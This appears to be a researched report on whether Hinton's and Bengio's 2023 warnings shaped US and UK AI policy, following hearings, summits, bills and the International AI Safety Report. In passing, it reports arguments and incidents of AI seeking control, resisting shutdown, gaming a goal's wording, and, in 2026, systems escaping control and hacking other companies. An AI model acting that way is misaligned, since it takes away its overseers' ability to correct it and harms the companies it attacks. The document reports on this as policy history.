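# Did Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's 2023 warnings move governments to act on AI?

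## What did Hinton and Bengio do and say in 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the computer scientists who built deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and most other prominent AI systems of the 2020s. In the spring of 2023, both publicly warned that AI could soon become more intelligent than people and escape human control. By the end of the year, Bengio had testified before a United States Senate subcommittee, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety and commissioned Bengio to chair a scientific report. It is hard to tell whether the warnings caused any of this, because ChatGPT, then only a few months old, was causing alarm on its own, and two open letters with many other famous signatories were circulating in the same months.

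A neural network is a mathematical system that learns skills by analysing data. It consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network gives the right answers. Deep learning means using networks with many layers. Few researchers believed in neural networks when Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023). In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to identify flowers, dogs and cars in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. Bengio began his research career in 1986, and became a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute.

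In March 2019 Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. ACM (2019), the association that gives the prize, credited them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". It also said that their peers were at first sceptical of the work, as Silicon Republic's *‘Nobel prize of computing’ reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution* reported. When Hinton and Bengio said in 2023 that most people were underestimating neural networks, they had already been right about that once. They were also criticising their own life's work, which made it hard to dismiss them as outsiders.

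| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter, an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio signs, Hinton does not. |
| April | Hinton tells Google that he is resigning. |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports Hinton's departure. |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, one sentence ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both men sign. |
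| July | Bengio testifies before a US Senate subcommittee. |
| 1–2 November | The UK hosts the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (the Bletchley summit). |

### Bengio and the pause letter

In about 2019, Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of machines smarter than people. In an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's argument that such machines could be dangerous but had not digested what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away to him, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

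When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability Bengio had spent years trying to build into neural networks. He was unsettled because OpenAI had probably done this with more computing power and longer training or better data, and no new principle that he could see. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap to human-level AI. He therefore cut his estimate for its arrival to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Bengio says his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, although Time describes a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT.

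In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was dated 22 March and was public by the night of 28 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Much of the letter was a programme for governments, as it also called for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

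More than 1,100 people had signed by that first night, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), and the institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk became the signatory most associated with the letter, and others included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Russell. The institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter had leaked before its embargo ended and that pranksters had added false names. According to the same page, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio and Russell. This matters more for the question of cause, because it means Bengio did more than sign.

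Bengio explained why he signed the letter in an April post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He worried most about people using AI for disinformation and about power becoming concentrated in a few companies or countries. He said it would be "technically wrong" to suggest that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself somewhat from the "long-termism" of other signatories. He had little hope that the companies would slow down, and he wanted regulation, international treaties and a wider public debate.

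By August, after reading more of the safety literature, Bengio had concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that researchers, himself included, had been racing to build such agents anyway. The change in his views was personally difficult, though less so than headlines suggested. He denied telling the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

Bengio already had policy experience. He had helped create the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. Officials who wanted a scientist with committee experience therefore had reason to know of him before he changed his mind about the risks of AI.

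### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton gave Google notice in April. On 27 April he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, and declined to say publicly what they had discussed. The New York Times reported his resignation on 1 May. Hinton told its reporter Cade Metz that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit.

Hinton tweeted the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said "has acted very responsibly" (quoted by CNN). He was correcting the many readers who had taken his resignation for a protest. He explained his reasons most fully to the Spectator, whose reporter met him ten minutes after the story broke (Lazarus, 2023, *The godfather of AI*). He called them "complicated". He was 75 and finding technical work harder. He wanted to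 praise Google's conduct, and the praise would sound more credible from outside the company. He also said that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself a little, even if the organisation never asks for it.

That account is milder than the one that spread. VentureBeat presented Hinton's departure as the most prominent sign of a growing rift between AI researchers and the companies that employ them. His regret was also milder than reported. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) led with Hinton's regret for his life's work, but Lazarus quotes him as saying "I don't really have regrets" on the day the news came out. If politicians reacted to Hinton's resignation, some were probably reacting to the version in the headlines.

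He warned that cheap fake text and images would leave the average person unable "to know what is true anymore", that AI would take over drudge work and perhaps much more, and that "bad actors" would find uses for it that nobody could prevent. He also saw a larger risk, that people would lose control of AI. He told Lazarus that people will let AI systems set sub-goals because that makes the systems efficient. More control makes any final goal easier to reach, he argued, so a capable system will tend to seek control even if nobody designed it to. He compared this to a baby who repeatedly drops a spoon to see his mother pick it up.

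Hinton said he had not worried about this before because, for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had assumed that brains were better than anything he was building. PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, shook him, as did the way digital systems share knowledge. Identical copies of a network can each learn something different and share it at once, while people have to teach each other slowly, by talking. Fortune (2023) quoted a comparison to 10,000 people who all knew whatever any one of them had learned.

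Hinton's forecasts shortened accordingly. In a 2021 speech he had called the prospect of robots taking over "a very long way off". In March 2023 he told CBS that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might be 20 or less. In May he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or longer, and he told Lazarus that his new estimate was "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". His numbers were not very consistent, and the questions differed a little between interviews, but his estimates had moved from several decades to between five and twenty years. Bengio arrived at the same range, though not in isolation from Hinton. In his August post, he credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May for the point about digital systems sharing knowledge.

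Hinton did not have a plan for dealing with the threat. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said the remedy for climate change is obvious, since people can stop burning carbon, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". A minister who listened to him in May 2023 would have come away worried but with few measures to propose in a bill.

### The extinction statement

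On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word sentence whose signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a regulator or a law. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that the center kept the statement short because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, and because he wanted people who disagreed about remedies to be able to sign together.

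More than 350 did. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed this one. The organisers plainly thought that the two scientists were their best asset. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opens with their Turing Awards and goes on to call them the two most cited computer scientists. Roose adds that the center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, Hinton among them, and that it reached the big laboratories from there. LeCun, who had the same prize, did not sign. (He had not signed the pause letter either, although Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that he had.)

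Bengio signed both letters, while Hinton signed only the second, four weeks after his departure became public. His job partly explains why he did not sign the first, but he also disagreed with it. He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and told Lazarus that China would carry on if the West stopped.

The timing helps separate the effect of Hinton's warnings from that of the pause letter. Governments had the letter for about five weeks without Hinton's name on it, and for the next four weeks Hinton was speaking with no letter of his own. Nothing a government did in April can be a result of his resignation, and the letter, which he had declined to sign, is a poor explanation for why officials sought him out personally in the first days of May. The separation is only partial, because the letter had already primed journalists and politicians to listen, and because Hinton had already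 spoken about the danger. In March he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity. Bengio's influence can't be separated from the letter's in this way, because he advised on it and spent April explaining why he had signed it. After 30 May, neither man's influence can be separated from that of the letters.

### Three levels of government action

"Governments acted" can mean several things, and whether the warnings caused the action depends on which one is meant. The lowest level is attention, when officials talk about a risk or to the people who warn of it. Hinton told the Guardian that the White House and Senator Bernie Sanders had contacted him after he left Google (The Decoder, 2023). The next level is institutions, when a government creates or funds a body to study the risk. For example, the British government chose Bengio to chair a "State of the Science" report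 on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day (University Affairs, *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*). That report is now called the International AI Safety Report. The highest level is binding rules, meaning laws a government can enforce.

A famous scientist can get a government's attention in an afternoon, because a phone call takes officials almost no effort. Setting up an institution requires a budget and a minister willing to spend it. Passing a law requires a drafted text, a majority, and overcoming opposition from everyone who stands to lose by it, which usually takes years. A warning can therefore easily win attention without affecting legislation.

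In spring 2023, a committee of EU lawmakers responded to the pause letter by calling on President Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit on AI. The letter probably did draw this attention from lawmakers. In the last week of April, before Hinton's resignation was public, the same committee agreed on draft rules that would force companies such as OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. None of the pause letter's demands concerned copyright, and the Future of Life Institute's FAQ of 31 March already listed the EU's AI Act among the initiatives the institute had been supporting. Alarm over ChatGPT may well have hurried the lawmakers, but they already had a bill before the letter and the resignation.

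## Did Bengio's testimony change what Washington did?

When the two scientists spoke up, the United States Congress had no bill as far along as the EU's AI Act, so a warning could more easily influence what it did. Bengio's best chance to do so came on 25 July 2023, when he testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. His testimony probably strengthened the position of two senators who already wanted to license AI companies, but Congress has not passed the law they were planning.

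### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Bengio testified alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told the senators that he and many other leading researchers had shortened their estimates of when AI would match human intelligence, and now believed it could be "within a few years or decades". The short end of that range worried him most, because he thought governments would need more than five years to prepare.

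The written version, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), put more emphasis on his peers' views and reported that Hinton and LeCun had moved to the same range. LeCun's agreement was useful support because he had signed neither open letter. But Hinton thought researchers probably already knew all the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked parts of reasoning.

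Bengio then set out four factors that governments can influence:

- **Access:** who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what oversight.
- **Alignment:** whether the system acts as its developers intend.
- **Raw intellectual power:** how capable the system is, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- **Scope of action:** how much the system can affect, either directly, for example over the internet, or through people.

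Bengio explained alignment to the lawmakers by comparing it to writing a contract. Nobody can anticipate every circumstance, so the other party can follow the wording and still defeat the contract's purpose. An AI system can do the same with a goal. It may even resist being turned off, because that would prevent it from reaching the goal. His example of scope was AutoGPT, a program that lets a chatbot act on the internet with no person involved.

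Bengio made three requests and wanted governments to act on them within months. The first was for national and international regulation, with licences for developers, independent audits, liability for harm and restrictions on systems that were too risky. The second was for much more research on AI safety, and the third was for research on defences against a "rogue AI" that has escaped human control. Several secure laboratories in different countries would work on these defences under joint oversight, so that if one government stopped being democratic, the others could still respond.

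Later in the hearing, Bengio said that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but didn't show the senators how he had reached it, and it is hard to see what data he could have used. The number is best read as a claim that rules would greatly reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

### What the senators took from it

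Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, and one of them, Jon Ossoff, asked no questions. Much of the questioning was about subjects other than Bengio's warnings. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, began with threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and phone scams. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, then asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. He also raised the Kenyan contractors who had been paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent text for ChatGPT. Marsha Blackburn talked about privacy and Nashville's musicians.

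Blumenthal was the senator who took up the loss of control. He said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary", that they remembered the idea of a machine out of control most, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those nightmares "in a way". He had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he wanted it to fund research on "countermeasures" against autonomous AI. He had read Bengio's testimony, in which countermeasures are one of the three requests, and neither Amodei nor Russell used the word in his opening statement. If a senator took any single idea from Bengio that day, it was probably this one.

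Blumenthal also said the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but Bengio answered that the timeline was very uncertain and that it could take a couple of decades. Amodei had come closest to a two-year forecast, but he was talking about biological attacks, which he thought AI might enable many more people to carry out within two to three years. So even Blumenthal's sense of urgency came partly from the head of an AI company, not from Bengio alone.

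Hinton was not at the hearing, but Bengio quoted him. When Blumenthal asked about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, Bengio asked, as Hinton had, whether we would allow people to open-source nuclear bombs if they were software. Blumenthal called the comparison apt. But he and Hawley had already written to Meta, the owner of Facebook, about the risks of its downloadable model LLaMA, so the comparison gave him a better way to express a worry he already had.

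The proposal for a pause made no progress at the hearing. Blumenthal noted that some experts had called for one and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell, who had both advised on the pause letter, did not take up the point. Bengio had not asked for a pause in his opening statement either.

### Where the licensing idea came from

On 16 May, ten weeks before Bengio testified, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the same subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. In July, before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal listed the standards on which he thought the two parties were converging: licences for high-risk development, testing and audits by independent bodies, limits on uses in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency, including watermarks. He said that this built on the previous hearing.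 Russell noted that the committee had already discussed licensing, outside testing and a national agency. Blumenthal and Hawley had also already introduced a first bill, which would deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media firms.

Bengio therefore did not originate the senators' plan. Altman had already proposed licensing in the same forum, and Blumenthal credited the earlier hearings. It is fair to object that Blumenthal had read Bengio's testimony before drawing up the list, and that the pause letter, on which Bengio had advised, called for regulators, audits and liability in March. Bengio may have had some indirect influence through the letter.

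Bengio had an authority that Altman lacked, because an executive who asks for licences can be suspected of trying to keep smaller competitors out. Bengio made a similar argument himself when Klobuchar asked why researchers should see social media companies' data. He said that many academics have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect. Blumenthal introduced him as a leading expert of worldwide renown. His independence and reputation probably made it easier to defend an agency as more than an industry request. It is difficult to say how much easier, because Blumenthal praised the whole panel in similar terms and was already convinced.

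In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Its five headings were licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Most of this matches what the two senators had said at the start of the July hearing, when Blumenthal listed licensing and transparency and Hawley named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. Research on countermeasures, the request Blumenthal seems to have picked up from Bengio, had no heading.

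The same group of senators kept pursuing AI legislation. In September 2025 Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to create an advanced AI evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The cosponsors came from Connecticut and Tennessee, the states of Blumenthal and Blackburn, according to the bill-tracking site Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The testing programme is closer to Amodei's first recommendation in July 2023 than to the licences Bengio proposed, although Bengio had also asked for audits.

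### The executive order and the Senate forum

The White House was acting separately. Four days before Bengio testified, it had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal called these commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" at the hearing. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, part of which required companies to report to the government when they trained systems with very large amounts of computing power. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it.

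Bengio gave his opinion of the order five weeks later, at a closed Senate forum on 6 December. The forum, part of a series organised by the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) called the order "an important first step" towards registering powerful systems, but said that it "does not impose controls". He had asked for licences in July, and the government had adopted a duty to report instead.

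Bengio now asked for more than he had in July. He said developers of a potentially catastrophic system should have to show that it is safe before they fully train and deploy it, as a drug company must with a new medicine. He argued that this would give companies a strong reason to pay for safety research, whereas they gain little by looking for flaws if the government has to find them. Because nobody can be sure how a system will behave before building it, he wanted regulators to use the amount of computing power as a rough guide to which projects need watching. He also wanted a regulator to be able to trigger an off-switch and to decide, instead of a chief executive, whether a powerful model could be released as open source.

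The forum's title is decent evidence that Washington was paying attention, since Senate leaders had named loss of control on their agenda and invited one of the scientists most associated with it. It is not evidence of any effect on rules. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The order's reporting duty was the closest the federal government had come in those years to a binding rule on frontier AI, and Bengio had considered it too weak while it was in force.

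### Hinton and Senator Sanders

Within days of resigning, Hinton was in contact with the White House and Senator Bernie Sanders, and he was receiving requests to talk every two minutes, according to *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023). "I'm not a policy guy," he told the Guardian. He expected to disagree with the government about national security, and as a socialist he objected to private ownership of the computing power behind AI.

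On 4 May, the day Royle's article appeared, the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials at the White House to discuss making AI products safe before release. The New York Times had reported Hinton's departure only three days earlier, and a meeting of four chief executives usually takes longer than that to arrange, so the news probably didn't prompt the meeting. The White House probably wanted Hinton's advice because it was already working on the subject.

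The contact with Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, lasted much longer. In November 2025 Hinton and Sanders appeared together at Georgetown University to talk about AI and unemployment (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). Sanders also cited Hinton on the risk that Hinton and Bengio had warned about. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he wrote that "Dr Hinton recently told me" it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans, and asked whether people might lose control of the planet.

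In March 2026 Sanders named both men in a bill to halt the construction of large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on safety reviews, jobs and several other matters. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) open with ten people whose statements or projects are meant to show the danger. Hinton is ninth, for his estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. The other nine run or founded large companies. A second list, of calls for regulation and pauses, includes four technology executives and a long extract from the pause letter. It ends with a call by Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders for a prohibition on superintelligence. Sanders clearly valued the two men's names, but he gave far more space to the executives and the letter.

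Six months later he proposed such a prohibition with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

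Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears in the announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, or in the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders cited recent events as his reasons for the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that some of their AI systems had escaped control and hacked into other companies, and all three had earlier promised to stop or delay development if the technology outran their safeguards. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he gave much the same reason when he unveiled the bill, telling reporters that it is irresponsible to let the companies continue if their own leaders admit they are losing control. Hawley reacted to the same incidents. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel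 US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes him demanding details of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that had grown out of an OpenAI test.

Both scientists were still involved. In an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) quoted Bengio, "the most cited living scientist in the world", as saying that the incidents "should serve as a wake-up call", and said he agreed. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported beforehand that Hinton was due to speak there alongside Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Sanders had already announced the bill by then, so Hinton was presumably invited to help persuade other senators.

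Most plausibly, the incidents explain why Sanders acted in September 2026, and the scientists had some influence on what he asked for. In March he had cited their call for a prohibition. The resemblance between the bill's other provisions and Bengio's advice is weaker evidence. The bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems, much as Bengio had recommended in December 2023, but Amodei had also told the July hearing that new models should pass safety tests before release.

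Sanders's bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In a June 2026 post that cited Hinton and Bengio, Sanders complained that Congress had done nothing since the experts' letter of 2023, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026).

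## What changed the British government's mind, and why did it choose Bengio?

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government thought it too early to regulate the models behind ChatGPT. By November it had founded an institute to test them, hosted a summit on their dangers and asked Bengio to chair a scientific report. AI companies seem to have done more to change Sunak's mind than either Hinton or Bengio, although of all the government responses of 2023, this change looks most like a result of the scientists' warnings. Sunak's advisers were hearing much the same warnings from the companies, probably before Hinton resigned.

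### Before the end of May

The government set out its original position in a white paper, a document that explains a policy before ministers legislate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that ministers thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that chatbots run on. Existing regulators would oversee how AI was used in their own sectors.

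Ministers then announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its main aims were to build Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the use of AI, though ministers also spoke of Britain as "a global standard bearer for AI safety". The taskforce was about a month old when Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in late May, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). So ministers had announced the money that later paid for safety testing before the news of Hinton's resignation.

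People around Sunak were already worried. In *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews, Dunn (2026) describes the role of Henry de Zoete, who arrived in Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Sam Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's voice, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed him that year on whether AI was an existential threat.

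Dunn reports that Hinton also warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence. Someone who was there remembered Hinton saying that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asking what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Dunn dates the conversation only to "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If that means within weeks, Hinton still worked for Google at the time, but it could equally mean the following summer. Dunn doesn't link the conversation to any decision.

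Hinton also told the BBC's Newsnight in 2024 that he "was consulted by people in Downing Street," as TechSpot reported. The part of his advice that he described was that a universal basic income, a fixed payment to everyone, would be a good idea because AI would take many routine jobs. Sunak's main speech on AI did not mention a basic income. The consultation suggests that Hinton had access, but it is poor evidence that he changed safety policy. In late May 2023 the Guardian included Hinton among the likely influences on Sunak, and noted that No 10 would not say what had changed.

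The pause letter's influence is easier to trace. On 17 April Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in the House of Commons to argue that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Dragos Tudorache, one of the two lawmakers steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, said that Sunak began seriously warning about AI only after the letter. Until then, he said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was not a neutral witness, because he had spent years working on a law and was annoyed with Sunak for not having one. He also said only that the change came after the letter, not that the letter caused it. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement also came after the letter and could have prompted the change.

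The government's choice of Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce is better evidence of the letter's influence. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed the letter and written a Financial Times essay urging people to slow the race to "god-like AI". After announcing the summit in June, Sunak's government appointed him and turned the taskforce's work towards safety. His essay may have counted for more than his signature, but the government would not have hired him if it had thought the letter's signatories were cranks.

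### The meeting of 24 May

In May, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei met Sunak in the cabinet room. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that after a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war.

That is clearly the extinction statement, but the dates do not fit. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) puts the meeting on 24 May, six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement. TIME can hardly have meant a later meeting. Officials reviewed Sunak's past dealings with Anthropic when he took a job there after leaving office, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions only one meeting, the 24 May roundtable.

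Sunak may have seen the statement early. The center had already shown it to experts and to the big laboratories, so the three men may have signed by then. Or the two sources, speaking long afterwards, may have confused two separate events. Either way, the official record lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, so the statement's publication, which came later, cannot have put extinction on the agenda. Hinton's resignation three weeks before the discussion could have, and so could the companies' briefings.

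It is also unclear who first suggested a summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads argued that Britain could lead an international one. According to TIME, Sunak invited them to a summit that his government was already planning. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. The companies did at least meet Sunak, and at that meeting they promised him early access to their models.

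Sunak promoted the summit on a visit to the White House in June, days after the extinction statement came out. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". This sounds more like a reference to Hinton and Bengio than anything else he said in public that year, but he didn't name them, and an audience of technology executives might also have thought of Hassabis or Altman.

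Sunak (2023) was more explicit about his reasons on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He quoted the extinction statement in full and credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", again without naming Hinton or Bengio. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. But he said leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were themselves giving the warning. That phrase describes the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind better than it describes Bengio, a professor in Montreal. It also matches the question Sunak reportedly asked in May about why people building this technology thought it might kill everyone.

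### Why Britain held a summit and passed no law

Fear of AI explains why Sunak wanted to act, but not why he chose a summit and a testing institute. In July, Bengio had asked the US Senate for licences and audits within months. But in October, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

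National ambition explains the choice better. Britain's leading AI company, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014, and Dunn argues that this left Sunak no option but to have Britain host other people's discussions. ITPro Today describes Britain as having struggled for relevance since Brexit and wanting to set itself apart from the EU's tougher line on American technology companies. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said the prime minister chose existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. So even the focus on losing control of AI, which looks most like Hinton's and Bengio's doing, came partly from wanting a topic that nobody else had taken.

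Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023) that Sunak pressed other countries in the weeks before the Bletchley summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The resulting Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories, including the United States and China. Governments and companies also agreed to work together on testing models and to hold more summits. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice. But the US commerce secretary used it to announce an American AI safety institute, and Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that Washington would not cede much of the leadership to Britain.

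Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test whether new models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or could escape their developers' control. TIME reported that by January 2025 they had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public release, with about ten times the American institute's budget. They depended on the companies' goodwill. British officials at first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, which would have allowed much deeper inspection. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The institute often keeps its results secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those results have led a company to fix anything.

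### Why the government picked Bengio

In his October speech, Sunak had proposed a global panel of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. On 2 November, the summit's second day, the UK government announced in *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that it had commissioned Bengio to chair the resulting report. The announcement introduced him as "a Turing Award-winning AI academic and member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board" and did not mention his warnings, the letters he had signed or his testimony to the Senate.

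The announcement also does not identify who chose him. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio writes only that he had "been given the responsibility". The officials involved already knew him because he had been advising the government's taskforce.

Hinton and LeCun had also won the Turing Award, so it alone can't explain the choice of Bengio. LeCun worked for Meta and had called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", which would have made him an awkward chair for a report commissioned at a safety summit. Hinton had only just left Google and by his own account was no policy expert. Bengio worked for a university, had committee experience and took the risk seriously. His warnings probably helped him by making his concern about the risk clear. They could also have counted against him, since he had advised on the pause letter and Sunak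 was promising investors that he would not stifle innovation.

The terms of the commission may have made that easier to overlook. The government told Bengio to summarise existing research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The position was prominent, but he could not repeat in the report itself the demands he had made to the Senate.

### How the report works

Each participating government nominates a member of an expert advisory panel. In February 2024 the science minister, Michelle Donelan, travelled to Montreal and unveiled the panel with Bengio. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* lists 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer, and Britain nominated its chief scientific adviser. A separate team of researchers writes the report under Bengio, and British civil servants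 run the secretariat. The drafting principles, which follow the IPCC's example, require the report to be comprehensive, objective and transparent.

The interim edition came out in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. More than 70 people had contributed to it, including the panel and 26 senior advisers with a wide range of views. Bengio summarises its risks in three groups:

- **Malicious use:** scams, deepfakes, disinformation, and cyber or biological attacks.
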